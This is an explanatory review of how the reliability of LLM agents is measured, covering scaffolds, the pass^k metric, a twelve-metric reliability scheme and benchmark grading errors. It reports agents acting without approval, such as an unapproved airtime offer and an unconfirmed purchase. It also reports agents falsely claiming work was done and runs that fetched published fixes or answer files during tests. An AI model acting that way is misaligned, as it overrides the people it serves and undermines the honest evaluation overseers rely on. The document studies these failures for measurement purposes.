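# The reliability of LLM agents: how to measure it, and whether better interfaces, self-checking, memory and fine-tuning improve it

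## What an LLM agent is and why its reliability belongs to the whole system

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text to follow it. By itself, it can explain how to change a flight but cannot change one. An LLM agent is a language model together with software that lets it act. The software describes the available tools to the model, runs the tool calls the model writes and returns the results, repeating this until the job ends. Companies now use agents for software repairs, customer service and office administration.

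Unlike most ordinary software, an LLM agent may succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time, even when nothing has changed. Research on agent reliability tries to measure how often this happens and find out what makes it rarer.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a project that runs many agents under one evaluation system, uses "scaffold" for the prompts, tools and control logic that turn a model into an agent. Many other researchers say "harness". A run is one complete attempt at one task from a fresh start. The grader is the benchmark's test of whether the run succeeded, and the agent does not normally see it.

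### A flight change, step by step

Suppose a passenger who bought a basic economy ticket this morning asks an airline's chat service to move her flight from Thursday to Friday. The rules and tools in this example come from the airline half of *τ-bench*, a customer-service benchmark (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024).

The scaffold first assembles a prompt from the airline's policy, descriptions of thirteen tools and the passenger's message. The model outputs either a message to the passenger or a tool call. Here it should output a message requesting her user ID and reservation number, then a call to the tool that looks up reservations. The scaffold runs that call, appends the result (the "observation") to the conversation, and repeats the loop by running the model again on the longer text.

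The record shows a basic economy fare. The policy forbids changing flights on those fares but lets anyone cancel within 24 hours of booking. So the agent should decline the change, offer to cancel and rebook, list the details, wait for an explicit yes, and only then cancel the old reservation and book the new one. The run stops when the passenger has nothing more to ask, or after thirty actions. The grader then compares the airline's database with the one end state that the policy and her wishes allow, and checks that the agent told her what she needed to know.

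A run can go wrong at almost any point. The model may misread the request and search for flights on the wrong Friday. It may choose the right tool but fill in a wrong argument. For example, the booking tool needs the number of bags to charge for, which depends on cabin and membership tier, and the tool does not check the number. Some wrong arguments are easier to recover from. A payment method missing from the passenger's profile produces an error message, which the model can act on. A tool may also time out. If that happens between the cancellation and the new booking, giving up leaves the passenger without a seat, and a careless retry might book her twice. The model may lose track of a rule and change the basic economy flight against policy, because the tool allows it. Or the agent may report that the task is finished when it has done only half of it.

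Yao and colleagues examined 36 failed runs of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o in the benchmark's retail half. Wrong arguments or wrong information accounted for 55% of the failures, and wrong decisions, often against the shop's rules, for 25%. In another 19%, the agent only partly carried out the request. For example, one customer asked it to correct the address on all her orders, and it stopped after checking one. Timeouts do not appear in the tally because the benchmark's tools are simple functions that always respond. To see how agents cope with timeouts, researchers have to inject faults, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) do in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*.

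The grader can also be wrong. An agent that cancels the ticket without waiting for the passenger to confirm has broken the policy, but it passes because the database ends in the correct state. The grader can also fail an agent that acted correctly. Sierra, the company behind the original benchmark, released a later edition, *τ³-Bench*, that corrected tasks whose expected actions were wrong.

### The same model in different software

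The outcome of that run depends heavily on parts of the system outside the model. When Yao and colleagues removed the airline policy from the prompt and changed nothing else, the GPT-4o agent's success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The rate for an agent using the weaker GPT-3.5 fell only from 10.8% to 9.6%, presumably because that agent had made little use of the policy.

Scaffolds also differ in less visible ways. Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent are three that programmers use for coding agents. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line and never trims the conversation, so a run ends once the history is too long for the model to process. Claude Code and OpenCode add tools for searching and editing files, and compress the history as it grows. Each of these choices changes the text the model receives at later steps, and therefore what it does next.

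Researchers disagree about how much the scaffold affects the score. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the choice among models of similar strength. They cite SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. The scores of six leading models in the standard scaffold spanned only 4.9 points.

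Comparisons like this are hard to interpret because they usually rest on a single run of each combination of model and scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that switching among four scaffolds changed GPT-4o's score on τ-bench's retail tasks by as much as 27 points. But the comparison used only fifteen tasks, run once each, and chance alone could change a score by about 13 points.

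Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models through the three coding scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, an older repair benchmark. They supplied the missing control by also rerunning combinations with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning with nothing changed. Across four models on the larger set of easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points.

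The averages hide large effects in some pairings of model and scaffold, though. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points. This deficit was associated with replies that hit a length limit, which OpenCode does not continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points.

For mature coding scaffolds, the claim that the scaffold matters more than the model looks too strong. On Liu and Han's hard tasks, the weakest model solved 10 to 15 of 45 and the strongest 36 to 38, a far larger gap than between any two scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues restrict their thesis to models of comparable strength, which these were not, so the result doesn't cleanly refute it. The gap between scaffolds may also be shrinking. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists GPT-4o at 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold,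 and the newer Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 at 73.2% to 77.6%.

Results outside coding are less settled. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how closely different scaffolds agree on the ranking of models. Its estimate is 0.85 on a benchmark for reproducing research papers but 0.15, with a very wide interval, on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark. On the same web-browsing benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better in one scaffold and OpenAI's models in another.

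A scaffold can also change how an agent fails without changing how often it fails. In one set of tests in *From Evidence to Action* (2026), moving the model GLM from one scaffold to another cut its rate of acting too early from 0.66 to 0.29 but raised its rate of not acting at all from 0.01 to 0.37. The overall failure rate stayed about the same, but the change in the kind of failure would matter to a business using the agent, such as an airline.

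Tools and tasks also change the figure. Sierra found that models handled a bank's customers better when they could explore the bank's documents freely, for example through a command line, than when they had only conventional semantic search. In Dan, Da and colleagues' *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the model Haiku 5.5 in mini-SWE-agent resolves 87.2% of all the tasks and 52.9% of the hard ones. Network access matters too. When Liu and Han first let agents browse the web, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen runs fetched the published fix from GitHub, so the pair discarded those runs. Memory also changes the system, because an agent that keeps notes from earlier runs is slightly different on its hundredth task than on its first.

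*Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a model to testing an engine, and testing an agent to testing the car under various driving conditions. The comparison is apt because nobody can check a claim like "Model X is 82% reliable" unless it specifies the model, the scaffold and its version, the tools, the memory and the set of tasks.

### Being able to do a task and doing it every time

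Even a fully specified success rate doesn't show how consistently an agent solves each task. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of runs on the same hundred tasks. Agent A always solves sixty of the tasks and never solves the other forty, while Agent B has a 60% chance on every task each time it tries. Over three runs of each task, Agent A solves the same sixty every time. Agent B solves about 94 at least once, but only about 22 all three times.

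The first count measures capability, meaning whether the agent can ever do the task, and the second measures reliability, meaning whether it does the task every time. Researchers call these pass@k and pass^k, where k is the number of runs. Agent B is more capable but less reliable. Which agent is preferable depends on the system around it. If an easy test can tell good results from bad, as with much code, B can keep trying until a result passes. If the first attempt takes effect, as when an agent cancels a ticket, A is much safer, because its operator can learn which forty tasks to send to a person.

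Real agents fall between the two. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) places agents in a simulated office for a working day and gives them everyday jobs where the hard part is dealing with colleagues. The best agent, built on OpenAI's Astra 6.2, passed 68.2% of tasks on a single run, 84.0% at least once in three runs and 50.0% all three times. The last two figures would both have been about 68% if the agent had always passed or always failed each task, like agent A, and about 97% and 32% if it had had the same chance of passing every task, like agent B.

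In one of those tasks, the agent plays a television programming director who must move an advertiser's slot but may not offer a replacement until the sales manager agrees. It did everything right in one of three runs. In the other two it offered the airtime without approval, and in one of these it tried to withdraw the offer after the email had gone out. The agent can do the task, but not yet reliably enough to be the only safeguard against an unapproved offer.

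*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) recommends addressing failures of capability with better models and failures of reliability with tighter constraints on what the agent does during a run. This distinction is a useful starting point but probably too simple. When an agent solves a task three times in ten, the task is partly beyond its ability and partly a matter of luck, and a stronger model may well help with both. Rabanser and colleagues argue more cautiously that better capability does not automatically bring better reliability, so evaluators have to measure reliability separately. They include consistency from run to run, robustness, predictability and safety in reliability.

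### Where the four remedies came from

Most attempts to improve an agent's reliability involve four kinds of change, each with a well-known early paper. SWE-agent (2024) designed a command interface for a model to edit code with. Reflexion (2023) had an agent write reflections on the feedback from one attempt and use them in the next. CoALA (2023) set out a general framework for agents, with memory as one of the main components. FireAct fine-tuned (further trained) a smaller model on a larger model's successful runs.

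Much of this work came from one group of researchers at Princeton University. Shunyu Yao's doctoral thesis, *Language Agents* (2024), covers Reflexion, FireAct and CoALA. His adviser, Karthik Narasimhan, lists Reflexion, CoALA and SWE-agent among his own research highlights, along with the benchmarks SWE-bench and τ-bench. Narasimhan also heads research at Sierra, where Yao worked on τ-bench as an intern. So some of the same people developed both the remedies and the benchmarks, though they did not always favor their own methods. The τ-bench paper leaves Reflexion's method out of its tests as unrealistic for customer service, because a real agent gets only one chance to serve the customer.

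### The benchmarks that recur

A handful of benchmarks supply most of the evidence on agents.

- τ-bench has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, with a language model playing the customer. Barres and Dong (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, added telephone support, where the customer has tools too and the agent must talk them through using them. In March 2026 Sierra released τ³-bench, with a bank's 698 internal documents to search and a version for live voice calls.
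- GAIA, by Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, consists of 466 questions that are simple for people but take web browsing and other tools to answer.
- *OSWorld* (2024) sets 369 tasks on an ordinary computer desktop, which the agent works by mouse and keyboard. Each task has its own grading script.
- SWE-bench asks an agent to fix a real problem reported on GitHub, and grades the fix with tests that the agent cannot see. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people screened for fairness; the top score had reached 97% by September 2026, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026). SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks that need longer changes. Dan and colleagues had to repair or discard 480 of them to make version 2, on which the best agent resolves 99.4%.
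- Terminal-Bench tests work at the command line, from compiling code to training models. Its version 2.0 has 89 handmade tasks, as *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes.
- Claw-Eval, by Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, runs each of 300 varied tasks three times and scores safety and recovery from faults as well as completion.
- ALFWorld is an older text game of household chores, and one of the places where Reflexion's authors tested their method.

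## Deciding what counts as reliable behaviour

Most of these benchmarks score each run as a pass or a fail. Anyone measuring reliability first has to decide what counts as a pass. An airline that counts only wrong bookings as failures will get a lower failure rate than one that also counts correct bookings made before the passenger agreed.

### What counts as a failure

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply this definition to AI in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions it covers, and evidence from those conditions. The evidence may no longer apply after someone changes the model, the prompt or a tool.

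Their own definition of failure includes unauthorized actions and privacy breaches, even when the task ends well, and correct answers that rest on invalid reasoning. But an agent that notices it lacks the information to decide and hands the case to a person has behaved reliably. A grader that checks only whether the task was completed would mark that run as a failure.

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) started from users' complaints. They ran a classifier over 163,487 Reddit posts and found 4,367 that described an agent failing someone who had delegated work to it. They sorted these failures into 23 categories, including exceeding the request, acting without approval, falsely reporting that work is done, and running on without progress. They left out simple inability, such as failing to solve a coding problem, which is most of what benchmarks count. In a follow-up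 study of 73 experienced users, the failures that people rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. The posts show that an agent can pass its developer's tests and still fail its user, but Reddit posters are self-selected, so the counts don't show how common each failure is.

Rabanser and colleagues think the engineering definition does not yet transfer to agents, because researchers have not agreed on what counts as a failure and have no fixed population of tasks to average over and no stable operating conditions. They propose measuring several kinds of behavior now and developing the formal theory at the same time. They leave out deliberate attacks, as well as uptime and ease of repair, which depend more on the servers than on the agent.

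### Four dimensions borrowed from safety engineering

To choose the behaviours, the team surveyed how industries such as aviation, nuclear power, rail and car making certify their systems, and found four recurring concerns.

Consistency means behaving the same way under the same conditions. Aviation standards require flight-critical software to be deterministic. An LLM agent, however, might approve a refund request in three runs and deny it in two, with the same customer and the same policy.

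Robustness means continuing to work when conditions change. Aircraft makers test equipment for it by exposing the equipment to extreme temperatures, vibration and lightning. For an agent, the change may be a database that returns its fields in a new order, or a customer who says "Friday AM" instead of "Friday morning".

Predictability means that the operator can tell when a failure is likely. Nuclear engineers model failure modes and estimate their probabilities, and many safety systems switch to a restricted mode when uncertainty is too high. Air Canada's chatbot had no such mode. It falsely told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after traveling, and a tribunal made the airline pay damages.

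Safety here means only that failures do limited harm. Aviation certification aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but allows minor failures to be far more frequent. Similarly, an agent fails if it puts a file in the wrong folder or deletes a shared drive, but any operator would treat the deletion as more serious.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that tests like these could have exposed several well-known failures before release, including a purchase OpenAI's Operator agent made without the user's confirmation. That is plausible, but they matched metrics to the incidents after the incidents had happened and did not test the products involved.

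### The twelve metrics

Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between pairs of runs in how often each type of action occurs (Jensen-Shannon divergence) |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of edits needed to turn one run's action sequence into another's (normalized Levenshtein distance) |
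| Consistency | Resources | exp(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Faults | Success rate with injected faults ÷ normal success rate, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio with altered data and tool formats |
| Robustness | Prompt | The same ratio with paraphrased instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, across groups of runs with similar confidence |
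| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of all success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², with outcome 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no rule violation |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, among tasks that have one |

The team then combines these metrics into dimension scores. Consistency is the average of outcome, trajectory and resource consistency, where trajectory consistency is the average of the two action metrics. Robustness is the average of its three ratios. Predictability is the Brier score, which penalizes both poor calibration and poor discrimination. Overall reliability is the average of these three dimensions and excludes safety.

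Some of the failures that Mittal and colleagues collected would barely show up in a measure of consistency. For example, an agent that spends an hour on every run without making progress uses its resources very consistently.

### Outcome consistency by hand

Suppose an agent attempts three tasks five times each, and solves one of them five times, another four times and the last one never.

- Solved 5 of 5: p = 1, so (2 × 1 − 1)² = 1.
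- Solved 4 of 5: p = 0.8, so (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.6² = 0.36.
- Solved 0 of 5: p = 0, so (2 × 0 − 1)² = (−1)² = 1.

The agent's outcome consistency is the average, (1 + 0.36 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.79.

Outcome consistency counts a task the agent always fails as much as one it always completes, so an agent that fails everything gets a perfect score. The metric is designed this way to separate variation from ability, but the score is misleading without the success rate. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's public dashboard, the least accurate of fifteen agents succeeds in 16.7% of runs and scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, while an agent that succeeds in 66.5% of runs scores 0.69.

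The metric also overstates the reliability of inconsistent agents when there are few runs. An agent with a true p of 0.5 should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly between passes and failures. They split 3-2 either way with probability 20/32, which scores 0.04; 4-1 either way with probability 10/32, which scores 0.36; and 5-0 either way with probability 2/32, which scores 1. The agent's expected score is therefore 0.025 + 0.1125 + 0.0625 = 0.2.

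In general, a task with true success rate p and K runs has an expected score of (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K. The second term shrinks as K grows, and for the coin-tosser it is 0.05 at twenty runs. Scores from different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable. Agent B, the earlier example with a 60% chance of success on every task, has a true consistency of 0.04, but its expected score with five runs per task is about 0.23.

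Outcome consistency scores copied from early versions of the paper need even more care, because they were calculated with a faulty formula. It gave 0 to any task whose runs did not all succeed or all fail, so four successes out of five scored 0 instead of 0.36. Readers spotted the error, and Princeton University has corrected the dashboard's main table.

### How the team ran the tests

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on 165 questions from GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench.

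Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the team set the temperature to zero, which makes a model always pick its most probable next word. Some variation remains even then, for example because rounding errors depend on how busy the server is. Reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so they ran on default settings. Any difference in consistency between reasoning models and the others may therefore be partly due to the settings.

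The team tested sensitivity to wording by having GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing capitals. One GAIA question about the population of a capital city became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". The team removed leftover formatting and very short variants but does not describe checking that each paraphrase kept the original meaning. Losing one detail can change the answer to a GAIA question, so some of the measured sensitivity may come from paraphrases that changed the question.

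The changes to the environment were mostly cosmetic. For example, a tool that used to return "flight_number" and "14:00:00" would return "flightNumber" and "2:00 PM", nested in an extra layer of structure.

To test how agents handle faults, software around the tools injected a fault into each call with probability 0.2. Few of these faults would reach the agent, because in the published pseudocode the wrapper first retries the call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first try, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. About 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would therefore reach the agent as failures, and an agent that makes ten calls would meet no fault in roughly four runs out of five. About 90% of the injected faults are explicit errors, and the most common are timeouts, server errors and rate limits. The rest are truncated, malformed or empty responses, which an agent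 could mistake for real answers.

After each task, the team asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also read the record of each run and judged whether the agent had broken any rules. On τ-bench, the rules prohibited making unauthorized changes, getting amounts of money wrong, skipping identity checks and giving in to customers who tried to talk their way around the policy.

### What they found

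Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

The overall reliability score probably exaggerates the contrast, because it had less room to rise. Robustness makes up a third of the score, and twelve of the fifteen agents on the dashboard, including the least accurate one, already have a robustness score of 0.92 or more. Overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87, while the same agents' accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. Outcome consistency is better evidence of a real problem, because it has plenty of room to improve and even the current frontier models have not improved reliably on both benchmarks.

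Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The team attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a task, which makes them vary more from run to run. Agents also chose a similar mix of actions each time but took them in a different order. Some of the gap between consistency of mix and consistency of order follows from the definitions, since runs with the same order must have the same mix but can share a mix without sharing an order. Resource use varied a lot, especially on GAIA, and for most models it became less predictable as the questions got harder.

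The median agent on the dashboard has a robustness score of 1.00 under faults, 0.96 under altered formats and 0.87 under paraphrase. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but do worse when the wording changes. However, so few faults got through that the tolerance of faults seems largely untested. The sensitivity to paraphrase looks more solid, at least as a difference between models. Capping the ratios at 1 does lower them all slightly, because it discards chance improvements under a disturbance but counts chance declines in full.

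Predictability has only partly improved. Agents' stated confidence has moved closer to their actual success rates, most clearly in Claude models. Discrimination, which is how well that confidence separates successes from failures, has generally improved on τ-bench but has stagnated or got worse on GAIA. An agent may therefore correctly expect to succeed on 80% of tasks and still be unable to tell which ones it will fail.

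The calibration gains need careful interpretation because higher accuracy alone can produce them. An agent that always claims complete certainty has a calibration score and a Brier score equal to its success rate. The most accurate agent on the dashboard succeeds in 80.0% of runs, with a calibration score of 0.80 and a Brier score of 0.81. Its discrimination is 0.54, where 0.5 is chance, so its confidence seems to carry almost no information about which runs succeed. Yet the agent has one of the better predictability scores in the table.

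On safety, the newest models broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

In late November 2026, the newest models on the dashboard were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all from April or May. The dashboard had no results on these twelve metrics for anything later, including the Astra 6.2 agent that led CoworkerBench.

### Why safety stays out of the average

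An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average score. Rabanser and colleagues therefore report safety separately and treat it as a hard constraint, so good consistency cannot offset any decline in safety.

This is the right decision, but the separate safety score has a milder version of the same problem. It equals 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, with weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99 (1 − 0.04 × 0.25), and so does an agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks (1 − 0.01 × 1). Readers can tell the two apart only if they look at compliance and harm severity separately. For an agent that can move money or delete data, a list of the severe violations is more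 useful than either number.

### When the grader is wrong

All of this assumes that the grader scores success and failure correctly. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) audited τ-bench by hand in *SABER* and listed errors in the answer keys of 24 of the 50 airline tasks. They estimate that such errors capped scores at about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks.

Some answer keys contradicted the airline's own policy. In one task, the passenger complains about a delay but does not want to change or cancel the flight. The policy allows no compensation in this case, but the key required a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy failed. Another key listed the wrong passengers' names on the new bookings. Others accepted only one result where the policy allowed several. For example, one key accepted a booking with no checked bags but rejected the same booking with three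 free bags.

Not all 24 tasks were necessarily graded wrongly. One correction only removes some flight searches from the key. Searches don't change the database, so the grader's target stays the same. At least one other correction is debatable. A customer says that someone has already approved a cancellation by phone, and the corrected key requires the agent to cancel the reservation, whereas the original required it to leave the reservation alone. Yet Rabanser and colleagues tell their safety judge to flag agents that accept false claims of authority without verification. They dropped all 24 tasks instead of adopting the corrected keys, so they didn't have to decide which key was right.

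When Cuadron and colleagues corrected the answer keys and clarified vague instructions, scores on the airline tasks rose from 45.3% to 78.9% for GPT-5, from 51.3% to 72.1% for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 49.3% to 58.5% for Qwen3-Thinking. GPT-5 moved from last of the three to first. Chance could explain the original order, since the six-point gap between GPT-5 and Claude amounts to nine runs out of 150, but it could not easily explain why GPT-5 gained 34 points and Qwen3-Thinking gained nine.

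Dropping the tasks has a similar effect. In Princeton University's *Benchmark* listings, the best accuracy is 58.8% for all 50 tasks and 83.1% for the 26 clean ones. Some of that rise may come from the remaining tasks being easier, a drawback of deleting tasks instead of repairing them.

Grader errors do not affect every metric in the same direction. Rabanser and colleagues found that predictability and safety improved for almost every agent on the clean tasks, while consistency and robustness did not. Wrong answer keys lower measured predictability because an agent that solves a task and confidently says so looks overconfident when it is marked as failing.

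Two kinds of benchmark error can offset each other in a consistency score. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that does the right thing in all five runs fails every one and gets a perfect consistency score of 1. If the instruction is vague, the agent may look erratic. Cuadron and colleagues mention a customer who asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, only one of which the grader accepts. An agent that chooses different cards in different runs will pass some and fail others without making a clear mistake. By their count, 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail ones lacked necessary detail.

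Coding benchmarks have a similar problem. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes tests that require an exact error message that the task never mentions. A programmer or agent who fixes the bug but words the message differently would fail the test.

Faults in the surrounding software can also raise scores. When Princeton University audited its GAIA setup, it found that the agent could open a file containing the correct answer, and that many runs had gone directly to online copies of the benchmark. The same audit found that a missing software component made the agent fail every task with an Excel file, so those tasks would have received perfect scores for outcome consistency.

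Someone measuring reliability on a limited budget should probably start by reading what a strong agent did on the tasks it fails every time. These tend to include the tasks with wrong answer keys or broken tools, as well as those that really are too hard.

### Is reliability just capability?

One objection to this scheme is that a good enough model would be reliable anyway. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it would be right to be certain of success every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but consider it irrelevant in practice, because agents are far from perfect and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. Two imperfect agents with the same success rate can still differ as agents A and B did, and only A's operator knows which tasks to debug or hand over.

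The reply is right about consistency, but the objection applies more strongly to the overall score. Across the fifteen agents on the dashboard, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92. Most of that correlation comes from the Brier score, whose own correlation with accuracy is 0.93. The correlation between accuracy and consistency is only about 0.54. Someone who already knows an agent's success rate therefore learns fairly little from its overall reliability score, and considerably more from its consistency.

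### Is consistency always good?

The other objection is that some users want variety. A brainstorming assistant that produces the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be of little use. An agent that tries different approaches may also cope better with obstacles than one that follows a fixed plan. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can reweight or drop any metric that conflicts with their purpose. They suggest leaving out trajectory consistency where flexibility matters and keeping it where someone has to audit what the agent did.

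That is sensible advice for a single company choosing an agent, but it makes the overall score less useful for comparing agents across companies, since each may weight it differently. It also leaves open how to treat consistent failure. Where the operator can test results and retry, an agent that solves a task two times in five is more useful than one that never solves it, although the first has an outcome consistency of 0.04 and the second has 1. Pass^k does not reward consistent failure, because an agent that always fails scores 0.

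### Two benchmarks, one scaffold each

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is narrow. Neither of their two benchmarks resembles a week of work on a large codebase. The airline results come from 26 tasks, so each task accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy. They ran the agents at a temperature of zero, which may make the agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The safety scores depend on GPT-4o's judgment, which can be unreliable.

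Each benchmark was also run with only one scaffold, so the results describe how the fifteen models behave in particular software. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, the same group found that Claude Opus 4.5 did drastically better in a scaffold built on Claude Code than in the group's own, especially after the team fixed a few grading errors by hand, according to Princeton University's *HAL* page. The group then declared the benchmark solved. The dashboard's ranking of models may therefore not carry over to the software that most programmers use. Rabanser and colleagues plan to repeat their reliability tests with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

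## Running the same task many times

Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, but most published agent scores come from a single run of each task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary when the same agent repeats the same tasks. They tested twelve combinations of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings. They ran each combination ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 runs in total. The gap between the highest and lowest scores for each combination ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent's scores ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. A developer who tested it once before a change and once after could have seen a 3-point gain even if the change had no effect.

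### From a count of successes to pass^k

Measuring repeatability takes four steps.

1. Choose the tasks, and fix the model, scaffold, tools and settings.
2. Run each task n times, each time from a fresh state.
3. Count the successes, c, for each task.
4. Choose k, calculate C(c, k) / C(n, k) for each task, and average over the tasks. The result is the estimate of pass^k.

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose an agent passes three of its five runs of a task. There are ten ways to pick two of the five runs, and three of those pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.3. One pair contains only failures and the other nine contain at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.9. The general formula for pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), again averaged over tasks. Both formulas need at least k runs per task, and both reduce to the success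 rate, c/n, when k is 1.

The fresh state in step 2 matters most for agents that change records. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks such as refunds and insurance claims. The benchmark resets the database and opens a separate tool session for every run. Otherwise, the first run might already have issued the refund that the second run is supposed to issue.

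Pass@k comes from code generation, where unit tests can pick out a good attempt. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in τ-bench for jobs like customer service, where the first attempt has to be right.

### Why pass^k is not the success rate to the power k

Suppose agents A and B from the earlier example each succeed in 80% of runs on ten tasks, instead of 60%. Agent A always solves eight of the tasks and never solves the other two. Agent B solves each task in 80% of runs.

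| | Success rate | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Agent B | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.998 |

Each of B's tasks contributes 0.8⁴, or 0.41, to its pass^4. Eight of A's tasks contribute 1 and two contribute 0, for any k. Raising the overall success rate to the power k therefore gives the correct pass^k for B, whose tasks are all equally hard, but underestimates it for any agent whose tasks differ in difficulty.

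With real agents the error can be large. In Yao and colleagues' retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in 61.2% of runs. If every task had been equally hard, its pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.612⁸). The measured pass^8 was a little under 25%, because the agent solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. Yao and colleagues also ran each retail task at least 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and found that success rates varied widely between tasks.

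*ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that, even for a single task, pass^k equals the success rate to the power k only if the runs are independent. A server outage or a cached reply can make several runs fail or succeed together. Spreading the runs over a few days probably makes them less dependent on each other.

### An unbiased estimate that looks wrong

Suppose an agent passes a task in 8 of 10 runs, and its developer wants to know pass^8. The formula gives C(8, 8) / C(10, 8) = 1/45, or 2.2%. The formula is a better rule for scoring a benchmark than raising 0.8 to the eighth power, although the 16.8% that this shortcut gives looks far more sensible here.

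To see why, assume that the agent's true success rate on the task is exactly 80%, so that its true pass^8 is 16.8%. Ten runs can still come out in different ways:

| Successes in 10 runs | Probability | Formula | Shortcut, (c/10)⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 27% | 20% | 43% |
| 8 | 30% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 or fewer | 32% | 0% | 6% or less |
| Average | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

On average, the formula is right and the shortcut is 12 points too high. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that the curve of p to the power k bends upward, so counts that are too high by chance raise the shortcut's average more than counts that are too low reduce it. Averaging over many tasks cancels the noise in the formula's estimates but doesn't remove the shortcut's bias.

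For a single task, though, the formula is very noisy when k is close to n. Any two sets of eight runs out of ten share at least six runs, so one extra failure spoils most of the sets at once. Milletarì and Kundu give the exact variance for a task with true success rate p:

Var = Σ [C(k, r) · C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)] · (p^(2k−r) − p^(2k)), summed over r from 1 to k,

where r is the number of runs that two randomly chosen sets of k have in common. For the task above, the standard deviation is 30 points with ten runs and 18 points with twenty. So nobody should quote 2.2% as that task's pass^8. Over a hundred similar tasks, ten runs each would bring the standard deviation of the average down to 3 points.

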